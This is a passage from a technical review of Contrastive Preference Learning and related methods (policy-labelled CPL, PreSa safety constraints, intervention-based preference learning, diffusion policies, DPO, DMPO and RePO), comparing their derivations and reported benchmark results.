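Taranovic and colleagues ran CPL with the original paper's recommended settings, which Hejna and colleagues had tuned on 10,000 comparisons. With 20 to 200 times fewer comparisons, a stronger pull towards the recorded behaviour might have helped. For their own method, Taranovic and colleagues used a setting that had scored best in their tests on three of the same MetaWorld tasks with 500 comparisons. Some of the gap may therefore come from tuning, though this doesn't explain why P-IQL, which also ran with recommended settings, did better than CPL.

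A further difference is the way in which the recorded behaviour is flawed. Taranovic and colleagues argue that adding independent random noise to each action, as in the original experiments, is a poor imitation of an unskilled operator, whose mistakes persist over time. (They describe the original data as expert actions with noise, but the policies behind them were only half-trained.)

CPL's performance may depend on the kind of flaw in the data. Clips from one noisy policy show different actions in similar situations, so comparing them gives some information about which action is better. A clip from a poor policy and one from a good policy may pass through quite different situations, in which case comparing them gives little information about what to do in either. This would fit CPL's poor results on mixed recordings, but none of these experiments varied only the type of flaw.

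Taranovic and colleagues also collected answers from ten people who did not write the paper. Each person compared 50 pairs of clips for the button task and 50 for the door task, and each of the ten training runs used one person's answers.

| Method | Button | Door |
|---|---|---|
| CPL | 47.5 | 55.6 |
| P-IQL | 53.2 | 64.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 44.7 | 73.6 |
| Preference Transformer | 55.2 | 76.9 |

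CPL scored slightly higher than behaviour cloning on the button task, well within the margin of error, and 18 points lower on the door task. P-IQL also did worse than behaviour cloning on the door task, so 50 answers from one person may be too few for either method. The scores don't show whether these people judged by regret, because CPL did just as badly on average with 50 computer-generated answers that matched its own scoring rule.

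In the D4RL experiments, a classifier extended 100 human answers to unlabelled recordings. The classifier needs a large number of these recordings, which Taranovic and colleagues did not have, so they tested An and colleagues' method without the classifier. The method succeeded in only 9 per cent of attempts on the sweeping task and 1 per cent on a peg-insertion task, even with 500 comparisons.

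## How has the loss been adapted to safety limits, human corrections and other kinds of policy?

CPL struggled with recordings from several policies. It also requires finished pairs of clips, one overall judgement on each pair, and a policy with computable log-probabilities. Researchers have changed the loss to relax each of these requirements. Some kept the regret model behind it, while others kept only its form, a logistic function of the difference between two scores.

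### Clips from good and bad policies

Cho and colleagues attribute CPL's poor performance on mixed recordings to what they call likelihood mismatch. In their example, an optimal policy earns 20 points by going through one state, while a poor policy does better by going through another, where it earns 10. Clips from the two policies therefore give conflicting evidence about which state is better. A learner that knows which policy produced each clip can attribute the conflict to the poor policy's mistakes, but one that assumes optimal behaviour throughout has to attribute it to chance in the environment and may conclude that the worse state is better.

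Their remedy, policy-labelled preference learning, attaches to each clip the policy that produced it. As described earlier, their definition of regret adds KL divergences to CPL's. The score of a segment becomes

S(σ) = α × sum over its steps of [log π(aₜ|sₜ) − D(πᵇ, π; sₜ, aₜ)]

where πᵇ is the policy behind the clip and D is the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences between πᵇ and π in the states that follow. The rest of the loss is the same as CPL's. The new term pulls the trained policy towards the policy behind the preferred clip, and pushes it away from the policy behind the rejected one.

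Calculating D exactly would require rerunning πᵇ from every state in every clip. Cho and colleagues instead treat the rest of the clip as a single run and average over the next L steps without discounting. With L = 0, the new term disappears and the loss is the same as CPL's.

Their main formula estimates each divergence from the one recorded action, as log [πᵇ(a|s)/π(a|s)]. Training can't change πᵇ, so the πᵇ term only adds a fixed number to each comparison, which affects how strongly that comparison counts. The π term adds more of the log-probabilities that CPL already uses. Over a whole clip, the weight on each action rises from one for the first action to two for every action after the first L. With this estimate, the method is close to CPL with extra weight on later actions. An appendix gives the loss with the full divergence, which also includes information about what πᵇ would usually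 do in each state.

When the policy behind a recording is unknown, as it often is, Cho and colleagues assume that it always takes the recorded action. πᵇ then drops out of the formula, leaving only the reweighted version of CPL. This did slightly worse than using the true labels on recordings from one policy and much worse on mixed recordings.

The new method beat CPL by 17 and 21 points on the two data sets from a single policy, and by 23 and 26 points on the two mixtures. Its largest gain was on the bin task with sparse, mixed data, where it succeeded in 83.8 per cent of attempts, compared with 18.0 per cent for CPL. On the door task, P-IQL beat the new method on all four data sets.

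Most of the lead therefore exists without any mixing. Cho and colleagues also reran CPL on the recordings that Hejna and colleagues had published, which come from one noisy policy per task. There the two methods were level:

| Published recordings | CPL, original report | CPL, rerun | Policy-labelled method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense comparisons | 66.6 | 64.0 | 65.0 |
| Sparse comparisons | 67.9 | 61.9 | 63.1 |

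When another group reran CPL's code on the original data, the results came close to the published figures on most tasks, though the plate task fell from 61.1 to 45.3 per cent with dense comparisons. CPL's collapse on the group's new recordings probably has more to do with how the group made and labelled them than with the number of policies that produced them.

The labels also cast doubt on the explanation. They came from an expert program's state values, so they don't depend on what the clip's own policy would do next. They follow CPL's definition of regret, so the new method can't have won by matching them better. A likelier reason is its stronger pull towards whole stretches of good behaviour.

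When a robot collects its own data, the policy behind each clip is known. Cho and colleagues tested this case by training from scratch on five MetaWorld tasks, without pretraining or a bias regulariser. Each comparison paired a clip from the newest policy with one from a policy chosen at random from the last 25. With 8.8 per cent as many parameters, the method performed about as well as PEBBLE, a two-phase algorithm that explores the environment before asking for feedback. The method's results depended heavily on which clips the program chose to compare.

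### Safety limits

A comparison shows which of two clips is better, but not whether either is acceptable. If both clips end in a collision, CPL still makes the actions in the preferred one more likely. People also have to weigh speed and safety in a single answer, and CPL has no way to determine which one decided it.

Gong and colleagues ask for two kinds of feedback instead. People compare clips by how well the agent does its task, and separately mark each clip as safe or unsafe. Their method, PreSa, uses the comparisons in the version of CPL that scores actions relative to a reference policy. It gives each clip a second score for safety:

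u(σ) = sum of γᵗ β log [π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)] − z

Here π_ref is the reference policy, β is a constant like α, and z is the average of the sum over all recorded clips. A clip has a positive u if the policy has moved towards it more than towards the average clip. In the program, logistic(u) stands for the probability that the policy classifies a safe clip correctly, and logistic(−u) for the same probability with an unsafe clip.

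The design comes from losses that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed for language models in 2024. The researchers drew on prospect theory, an economic theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Here the reference point is z. When Gong and colleagues removed it, the method struggled to find safe policies.

The safety labels then enter as a condition on training:

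minimise the CPL loss, subject to: average probability of correct classification ≥ δ

With δ = 0.9, a typical safe clip must score about 2.2 above the average and a typical unsafe one about 2.2 below it. A standard technique, the Lagrangian method, turns the condition into a penalty:

loss = CPL loss + ν × average of w × (δ − probability of correct classification)

The multiplier ν, which is never negative, grows while the policy misses the target, making safety count for more, and shrinks once the policy meets it. The weight w differs between safe and unsafe clips because a data set may contain far more of one kind. In one task, 15,955 of 20,000 clips were unsafe. Without the weights, the average cost over four tasks rose from 0.29 to 3.72, and any cost above 1 breaks the limit.

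The penalty uses the probability itself, whereas CPL uses its logarithm. A clip with a 50 per cent chance of correct classification therefore affects training about five times as strongly as one with a 5 per cent chance. This protects the policy against wrong labels, but it may leave some dangerous behaviour uncorrected. Because the condition applies to an average, good scores on many clips can offset bad scores on a few.

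A larger gap lies between classifying recordings and behaving safely. Gong and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − τ, the average on N recorded clips differs from the average on all such clips by at most

2R + √(ln(2/τ) / 2N)

where R measures how flexible the set of possible policies is. With 20,000 clips and τ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.01. They take this as assurance that a policy that looks safe on the data will stay safe in use. But the bound covers only new clips from the same source as the recordings. The trained policy may reach situations that the recorded policies never did, and the bound is silent about those.

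The evidence for safety must therefore come from running the policies. Gong and colleagues did this on 38 simulated tasks from three collections, where robots, drones or cars earn reward while avoiding hazards or keeping below a speed limit. They compared PreSa with Safe RLHF, which learns a reward and a cost from feedback and then searches for a policy that respects a cost limit. They also trained policies to imitate only safe clips or only safe complete runs, and gave the second method access to the true costs. The table gives the average reward and cost, and the number of tasks on which the cost stayed at or below the limit of 1.

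| Method | Tasks within the limit | SafetyGym (21 tasks) | BulletGym (8) | MetaDrive (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 31 | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.51 |
| Safe RLHF | 12 | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.37 / 1.25 |
| Imitating safe clips | 21 | 0.38 / 1.34 | 0.53 / 2.11 | 0.10 / 0.17 |
| Imitating safe runs | 31 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |

PreSa was much safer than Safe RLHF but earned less reward. It did as well as a method that could see the true costs, which is a good result for feedback this simple. Its average cost on SafetyGym is above the limit, though, mostly because a few tasks have costs between 3 and 6. The ten SafetyGym tasks in Gong and colleagues' main results have an average cost of 0.78, which is lower than the average across all 21.

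Raising the threshold δ made the policy safer but lowered its reward. In a task where a ball has to run without leaving a safe zone, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 1.94 to 0.09 and the reward from 0.35 to 0.19. With 500 pairs of clips, the average cost on BulletGym was 1.09, just above the limit, compared with 2.01 for 100 pairs. With 30 per cent of the safety labels reversed, the cost exceeded 1 on two of the four tasks tested.

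They also tried deleting every pair in which the preferred clip was unsafe, but this made the policies worse. The average reward on BulletGym fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77. The policy evidently still learns how to do the task from comparisons between unsafe clips, and learns what to avoid from the labels.

PreSa's derivation assumes the regret model, but these tests trained it on answers from a program that compared clips by their summed rewards. Gong and colleagues argue that an optimal advantage is only a reshaped reward, and optimising either one does lead to the same best policy. However, the two can rank a pair of short clips differently, which is why Knox and colleagues proposed regret.

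A smaller test used human judgements of simulated driving through an intersection and around a U-turn. CPL learned from a single overall judgement covering both task and safety, while PreSa learned from separate judgements of each. Human evaluators, who didn't know which method had produced each drive, judged 85 per cent of PreSa's drives safe, 77 per cent of CPL's and 63 per cent of Safe RLHF's. With 30 drives per method on each task, PreSa's advantage over CPL is about five drives in 60, which is too small to establish that separate questions are better.

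### Corrections from a person who takes over

People supervising a robot often watch it and take the controls when something is about to go wrong, rather than compare clips. A takeover shows which action the person rejected and which they chose instead, but it doesn't produce the two finished clips that CPL needs.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, turn each takeover into several comparisons. Suppose a car is drifting towards a barrier. The procedure is as follows:

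1. The agent proposes an action, such as steering straight ahead.
2. A program predicts where the car would be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept repeating that action, and shows the path on the screen.
3. If the path ends badly, the person takes over for those ten steps and steers left.
4. The program assumes that the person would also prefer steering left to steering straight in the first L predicted states, each a little closer to the barrier.
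5. It stores one comparison for each of these states.

The person steers away before the car reaches the predicted states, so the method can teach the policy what to do close to the barrier without taking the car there. Methods that only imitate the person's corrections learn from the safer states where the corrections happened.

The loss has two parts:

loss = − average over comparisons of log logistic(β log π(a⁺|s) − β log π(a⁻|s)) − average over takeovers of log π(a⁺|s)

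Here a⁺ is the person's action and a⁻ is the agent's. In the first part, s is a predicted state, and in the second it is the state in which the person took over. The first part is the CPL loss for single-step segments in the same state, with β in place of α. But Cai and colleagues took it from Contrastive Preference Optimization and don't assume the regret model. Someone who takes over may well be judging the agent's action against a better one, which would fit regret, but the method doesn't depend on this.

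The theory behind the method concerns the choice of L instead. Under some conditions, including a small β, Cai and colleagues prove that the agent's shortfall from the person's own performance is at most proportional to

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

The term ε is the gap between the training loss and the loss that the person's own policy would achieve. δ_dist is the difference between the states in the comparisons and those the agent visits, and δ_pref is the error from assuming that the person's action would still be right in later states. A larger L reduces δ_dist because the comparisons cover more of the road ahead, but it increases δ_pref because an action such as steering left may be wrong four or five steps later. In the driving tests, L = 4 gave the best results.

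In the main test, a person supervised a car in the MetaDrive simulator for 12 minutes (10,000 steps) and controlled it for 2,900 steps. The trained car then completed 76 per cent of its test drives without help, compared with 95 per cent for the person. The strongest competing method, Proxy Value Propagation, which learns values from takeovers, completed 46 per cent after the person had controlled the car for 4,900 steps. Behaviour cloning completed none, even with 20,000 steps of human driving.

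The better results in these tests could come from the display as well as the loss, since a person who sees the predicted path can step in earlier. Another set of driving tests separates the two by replacing the person with a trained program that follows the same takeover rule each time.

| Training | Successful drives |
|---|---|
| Both parts of the loss | 81% |
| Imitation of the corrections only | 42% |
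| Comparisons only | 4% |
| Both parts, with random actions as the rejected ones | 38% |
| Both parts, with a simple motion model for the predictions | 78% |

Adding the comparisons to imitation learning nearly doubled its success rate, but training on the comparisons alone failed. The person's action wins every comparison, so CPL's loss keeps falling as the rejected action becomes less likely. Cai and colleagues credit the imitation term with keeping the policy close to the person's actions. The random-action test shows that the method depends on learning from the agent's actual mistakes.

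The last row matters for use outside a simulator, because the main version predicts the car's path by running the simulator ahead, which is impossible on a real road. With the simple model, which calculates only the car's own path and assumes that all other traffic stands still, the method scored only three points lower. It also still beat the other methods on driving and table wiping with up to 25 per cent noise added to the predictions, and on fitting a metal ring over a peg with up to 12.5 per cent.

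Cai and colleagues ran every experiment in simulation and left physical robots to future work. They also assume that the person always knows the best correction and makes it accurately. Cho and colleagues tested their method only on simulated machines, as did Gong and colleagues.

### Policies that turn noise into actions

All the methods so far need log π(a|s), which is easy to compute for a Gaussian policy. Diffusion policies can represent action distributions with several peaks, while a Gaussian has only one. They turn random noise into an action by removing the noise over a series of steps, and different starting noise can lead to different good actions.

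A diffusion policy doesn't directly give the probability of an action. Many noisy paths can end in the same action, and calculating its probability means adding up all of them. *Aligning Diffusion Behaviors with Q-functions for Efficient Continuous Control* (2024) therefore concludes that methods such as CPL, which align Gaussian policies or policies with a fixed list of actions, can't be applied to diffusion policies. It proposes a different design, the bottleneck diffusion model, to make preference methods usable. It also trains on estimated action values, which show how much better one action is than another, while a preference shows only which is better.

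Flow-matching policies, which learn a motion that turns noise into an action, have a similar difficulty. Vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction as input, also have it if they produce actions in either of these ways. Other models output an action as a sequence of symbols, as a language model outputs words. These models give each symbol a probability, so CPL's loss would apply to them directly.

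A cheaper approach replaces the log-probability with an error that training already calculates. To train a diffusion policy, a program adds known noise to a recorded action and asks the network to predict that noise. The network predicts well for actions like those it has learned to produce, so a low error suggests a probable action. The score of a segment becomes

S(σ) = − α × sum over its steps of γᵗ × (average error in predicting the noise added to aₜ)

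and the rest of the loss is unchanged. This is the substitution in the 2026 work on progress-guided preference generation mentioned earlier.

Replacing log π with a diffusion policy's negative denoising error keeps the form of CPL but loses its theoretical basis. With suitable weights on the different noise levels, the negative error is a lower bound on log π, up to a constant. Reducing the error on a preferred action therefore raises the lower bound on its probability, but increasing the error on a rejected action lowers only the bound and may leave the action's actual probability unchanged.

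Lowering the scores of some actions in a state also no longer has to raise the scores of others, whereas it must with a Gaussian policy. A noise-prediction network can predict noise less accurately for rejected actions without becoming more accurate for any others. This lowers the loss without teaching the policy what to do instead, so keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour becomes more important.

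*Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024) uses the same kind of data as CPL, which is recorded behaviour without rewards and pairs of equally long segments sorted into winners and losers. It adds a regulariser based on the forward KL divergence from the recorded behaviour. This divergence is large where the policy gives little probability to actions in the recordings, so reducing it amounts to imitation. Diffusion policies already learn to imitate by predicting noise, without calculating a probability, so this term is easier to add than the preference term.

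## How is the method related to direct preference optimization for language models?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. Like CPL, it needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published it in May 2023, five months before CPL. Rafailov also worked on CPL and proposed the link between advantages and log-probabilities on which it rests. The DPO loss for one pair is

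loss = − log logistic(α log [π(y⁺|x)/μ(y⁺|x)] − α log [π(y⁻|x)/μ(y⁻|x)])

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one. π is the model being trained, and μ is the reference policy, usually a copy of the model saved before this training. A larger α keeps π closer to μ.

### One prompt, one reply

Hejna and colleagues derive DPO as a special case of CPL in which the prompt is the state, the whole reply is a single action, and the task ends after that action.

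1. The optimal advantage of an action is A*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state) − V(s). No state follows the reply, so the middle term is zero and A*(s, a) = r(s, a) − V(s).
2. Both replies answer the same prompt, so V(s) is the same for both and cancels when the preference model subtracts one score from the other. What remains is logistic(r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻)), so regret and reward predict the same answers.
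3. DPO looks for the policy with the highest expected reward minus α times its KL divergence from μ. That policy is π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp([r(s, a) − V(s)]/α), which is the maximum entropy identity with an extra factor μ.
4. Solving for the reward gives r(s, a) = α log [π*(a|s)/μ(a|s)] + V(s). Putting this into the formula from step 2 cancels V(s) again and leaves the DPO loss.

Suppose the original model, μ, gives reply A a probability of 20 per cent and reply B 80 per cent, and people prefer A 73 per cent of the time. With α = 1, CPL without a reference would train the model to give A 73 per cent of the time. DPO multiplies the original odds of A, 0.25, by the odds that people prefer it, 2.7, so the model gives A about 40 per cent of the time. If μ gives both replies the same probability, the two methods agree.

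Because the two preference models make the same predictions here, DPO's success with single replies is no evidence that people judge by regret.

### From one reply to many steps

For longer segments, Hejna and colleagues replace α log π in the CPL score with the log-ratio:

S(σ) = sum over its steps of γᵗ α log [π(aₜ|sₜ)/μ(aₜ|sₜ)]

The paper describes this as a multi-step generalisation of DPO that nobody had considered before. An earlier section treated the penalty for departing from μ as a way to keep the policy close to the data, but it also changes the assumption about raters, who must now judge each action by its advantage under the penalised objective.

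Such a rater gives extra credit for good actions that the reference rarely takes. For example, two states might each have one acceptable action, which the optimal policy almost always takes. The reference takes it 90 per cent of the time in the first state and 1 per cent in the second. With α = 1, the actions score 0.1 and 4.6, so the model predicts that people prefer the second 99 per cent of the time. Ordinary regret is zero for both actions, so it would predict an even split. Hejna and colleagues' computer-generated labels didn't follow the reference version of regret, but they found that the loss still worked in many settings.

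A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so we can also treat each token as an action. The probability of the reply is the product of its token probabilities, so with γ = 1 the token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the whole reply. The multi-step loss is then the DPO loss, just as it is when we treat the whole reply as one action.

### When regret and reward give different answers

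The two preference models can make different predictions when the two options being compared start from different states. Suppose a reply to an easy question earns 5 points out of a possible 8, and a reply to a hard question earns 3 out of a possible 3. The reward model gives the reply to the easy question an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. The regrets are 3 and 0, so the regret model gives the reply to the hard question a 95 per cent chance. Standard DPO data pair replies to the same prompt, so this difference does not arise.

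The two can also differ in conversations with several turns. An assistant might guess what a user wants, which earns 1 point, or ask a question, which earns nothing now but leads to an answer worth 3. If raters see only that turn, the reward model predicts a 27 per cent chance that they prefer the question, while the regret model predicts 88 per cent. Hejna and colleagues suggested multi-turn dialogue as a promising use for CPL, but in 2023 they knew of no dataset of multi-step comparisons for language models.

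Tool use can introduce randomness into a language model's task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that when a language model acts on an outside system, the effects of its actions may be unknown or random, the reward may come late, and some actions can't be undone. It concludes that such agents need true multi-turn reinforcement learning.

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out how far a DPO-style loss can go. Their agents solve mathematics problems by writing code, running it and reading the output. They assume that comparisons follow the value u of the complete run, such as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If π* is the best policy under a penalty for departing from μ, then

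u = α × sum over turns of log [π*/μ] + V(prompt) + luck

The luck term from the lottery example, summed over the turns, comes from the tool's responses here. A program's output depends only on the code the agent wrote, so this term is zero. V(prompt) cancels because the two runs share a prompt. This leaves the multi-step score above, even though Xiong and colleagues started from outcomes and Hejna and colleagues from regret.

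With an unpredictable tool, such as a live search engine, the luck term doesn't vanish, so the sum of log-ratios is the right score only if people base their comparisons on regret.

Suppose a risky command saves the user a minute nine times in ten, which scores 1 point, and otherwise deletes a folder, which scores −100. A safe command always scores 0. People who compare outcomes prefer the risky run about 66 per cent of the time, and the agent learns to choose the risky command equally often if α = 1 and the reference policy chooses both commands with equal probability. People who compare by regret almost always prefer the safe command. Automatic checks of the final result, a common source of labels for agents, necessarily measure outcomes.

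### Results with agents

Xiong and colleagues exclude the tool's output from the loss, so that training adjusts only what the model wrote. They label solutions by checking the final answer, and repeat the procedure with new solutions from the latest model. The accuracy of a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters rose from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. A newer 9-billion model gained less, going from 84.1 to 86.3 per cent on GSM8K and from 51.0 to 54.5 per cent on MATH. The starting models had already been trained by imitation, so the gains measure the effect of the whole procedure, including the repeated rounds.

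Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, object to using DPO over several turns. In their derivation, the reward for each turn equals a log-ratio plus a term that depends on the state. These terms cancel when comparing two single replies to the same prompt, but not when comparing two multi-turn runs, because the runs pass through different states.

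The objection is too strong for predictable environments. The state-dependent term is V(s), but the full formula for a turn's reward also subtracts the discounted value of the next state. These values cancel from turn to turn, leaving only the value of the shared prompt if the runs are complete. The objection holds when tools respond at random and raters judge by outcome, but it doesn't apply to CPL, which scores regret directly.

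Their remedy, DMPO, penalises the agent for ending up in different situations from the reference, instead of for choosing differently in each situation. The calculation uses the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that an agent spends in each combination of state and action. The unwanted term is then the same constant for every state. A longer run adds up more copies of it, so Shi and colleagues also divide each run's score by its discounted length. Their loss is DPO's, summed over turns, with the weight

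φ(t, T) = γᵗ (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ) / (1 − γᵀ)

on turn t of a run with T turns. For five turns and γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16, so early turns count most. CPL's weights with the same γ are 1, 0.90, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is an approximation, because an agent's state contains its whole history and there may be no policy with the occupancy measure their formula requires.

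They tested 7-billion-parameter models in three simulated environments: shopping on a website (WebShop), elementary science experiments (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). The preferred runs came from experts and the rejected ones from the model. When the rejected runs included repetitive or meaningless ones, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. DPO scored 0.04 higher on one set of household tasks. The next table gives average rewards for a Llama 2 model after the researchers removed the meaningless runs.

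| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of experts | 0.631 | 0.568 | 0.560 |
| PPO | 0.642 | 0.594 | 0.517 |
| DPO loss with repeated exploration | 0.698 | 0.685 | 0.611 |
| DMPO | 0.701 | 0.724 | 0.617 |

DMPO and DPO both beat imitation and PPO, whose scores come from an earlier study. The gap between DMPO and DPO was small except on the familiar science tasks. DMPO's clearest advantage was with long rejected runs, where DPO's performance fell quickly.

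CPL's experiments used segments of equal length, but its theory doesn't require this, since extra steps after a task has ended score zero. Shi and colleagues therefore overstate the restriction when they write that CPL works only for pairs of equal length. DPO routinely compares replies of different lengths.

A remaining weakness is that one label covers the whole run. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) trains an agent with the same sum of log-ratios and calls this supervision coarse. If an agent makes a poor search, recovers, and wins the comparison, the loss makes the poor search more likely too.

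### Regret that depends on who wrote the reply

*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* adapts the policy-labelled method from robot control, described in the previous section, to language models. Its method, RePO, treats a reply as a series of reasoning steps. The state s is the question plus the steps so far, and the action a is the next step. The regret of a step is

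regret(s, a) = V*(s) − Qᵇ(s, a) = −α (log [π*(a|s)/μ(a|s)] − D)

This is Cho and colleagues' regret with the reference μ added, and the behaviour policy is now the model that wrote the reply. D still measures how far that model departs from the optimal policy in the steps that follow. If the model is optimal, D is zero and the score equals the multi-step score above.

Suppose a strong and a weak model write the same step, which the optimal policy takes twice as often as the reference policy does. With α = 1, the log-ratio is 0.69 for both. If D is 0 for the strong model and 0.5 for the weak one, subtracting D gives scores of 0.69 and 0.19, and the predicted chance that people prefer the strong model's step is 62 per cent.

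The case for this term is weaker for text than for robots. An appendix to the RePO paper concedes that the likelihood mismatch behind Cho and colleagues' method doesn't arise in reasoning, because the next state is the old text plus the new step, though the main text still lists it as a weakness of DPO. The paper relies instead on the argument that people imagine how an attempt will continue. That is plausible for a partial reply, but a rater who has read a complete reply knows how it continued and has little reason to mark down an early step for what the writer might have done next.

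RePO estimates D from the recording, as Cho and colleagues did, but averages over all the remaining steps of the reply instead of a fixed number. This again mainly changes how much each step counts. In a reply with five steps, the weights on log π are 1, 1.25, 1.58, 2.08 and 3.08, whereas DPO weights every step at 1. RePO therefore puts the most weight on the end of the reply, where the final answer usually is, while DMPO puts the most on the beginning.

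A second version, RePO-det, avoids the need for the writer's probabilities by using the same shortcut that Cho and colleagues used for unlabelled recordings. It also helps when the writer and the model being trained tokenize text differently.

### How RePO performed

The researchers trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. For the chat tests, four other Qwen models each answered 16,000 prompts, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers. Each training pair consisted of the best answer and a random one of the other three. The paper calls these tests human preference alignment, but AI models supplied all the training labels and judged all the results. Each figure in the table is the percentage of prompts on which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to a fixed rival's. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for answer length. KTO is the loss by Ethayarajh and colleagues that inspired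 PreSa's safety score.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 1.7B | Arena-Hard, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 23.9 | 23.4 | 44.5 |
| KTO | 34.7 | 30.4 | 63.9 |
| RePO | 36.6 | 27.1 | 60.1 |
| RePO-det | 35.0 | 26.6 | 59.9 |

RePO is well ahead of DPO, but KTO beats RePO on Arena-Hard at both sizes, so the paper's claim that RePO consistently outperforms existing methods is too strong. RePO-det comes close to RePO even though four different models wrote the answers, so knowing who produced the data seems to matter much less here than it did with mixed robot recordings.

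For mathematics, a Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K and MATH training problem, and a program paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved when the model always picks its most probable next token.

| Method | GSM8K, 1.7B | MATH, 1.7B | GSM8K, 4B | MATH, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.7 | 48.5 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 77.3 | 53.4 | 87.9 | 56.7 |
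| KTO | 79.7 | 54.4 | 90.8 | 67.4 |
| RePO | 80.5 | 54.5 | 90.6 | 65.5 |
| RePO-det | 80.7 | 54.8 | 91.1 | 65.7 |

RePO beats DPO in all four columns, and DPO even makes the larger model worse on MATH. However, the researchers tuned settings only for RePO and RePO-det, and ended up with a learning rate ten times higher than the one they used for the other methods. This may explain some of the gap. When they sampled tokens at random and repeated the test five times, KTO's average was higher than RePO's on both GSM8K and MATH at both model sizes, though only narrowly on GSM8K for the smaller model. RePO still led at 1.7 billion parameters on Minerva, a set of problems unlike the training data, by 20.5 per cent to 16.4.

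RePO-det also worked on models from another family. A base Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, trained with RePO-det on the same Qwen solutions, solved 62.2 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 61.6 per cent for KTO and 44.5 per cent for DPO. The instruction-trained version's score rose from 42.2 to 46.5 per cent on MATH but fell from 82.0 to 80.4 per cent on GSM8K.

### Do people judge unfinished answers as worse?

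The RePO paper also claims that regret inherently favors complete answers. Under its lemma, the regret of a correct final step is never greater than the average regret of the steps before it if the writer is closer to the optimal policy than to the reference.

The printed proof has a sign error. The average regret of an earlier step is α times the writer's divergence from the optimal policy, minus α times its divergence from the reference, plus the term for future steps. Under the stated condition, the first two terms sum to a negative number, but the proof treats their sum as positive.

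The lemma fails in a small example. Suppose the writer is the optimal policy and takes a good step 90 per cent of the time, while the reference takes it half the time. After that step, both always give the correct answer. With α = 1, the final step has a regret of 0, but the earlier step has a lower average regret of −0.37. The argument works under the opposite condition, when the writer is closer to the reference.

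An experiment also tests this claim independently of the proof. The researchers cut the last 16 to 80 tokens off correct solutions and added about 30,000 pairs in which the complete solution was preferred to the shortened one. On the smaller model, DPO's GSM8K score rose from 72.6 to 77.7 per cent, while RePO's stayed at about 80. On the larger model, DPO's score rose from 85.2 to 88.6 and RePO's from 90.6 to 91.0. The researchers conclude that RePO already contains this preference, which DPO has to learn from data.

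DPO's starting score is uncertain, though. In the main results for the same model and benchmark, DPO scored 77.3 without any extra pairs, almost the score it reached here with 30,000.

RePO's flat scores also have a simpler explanation. A complete solution and its shortened copy differ only in the last tokens, so training on these pairs with DPO makes the end of a correct solution more probable. RePO already gives the end of each solution extra weight, so its scores would be flat whether or not people judge answers by regret.
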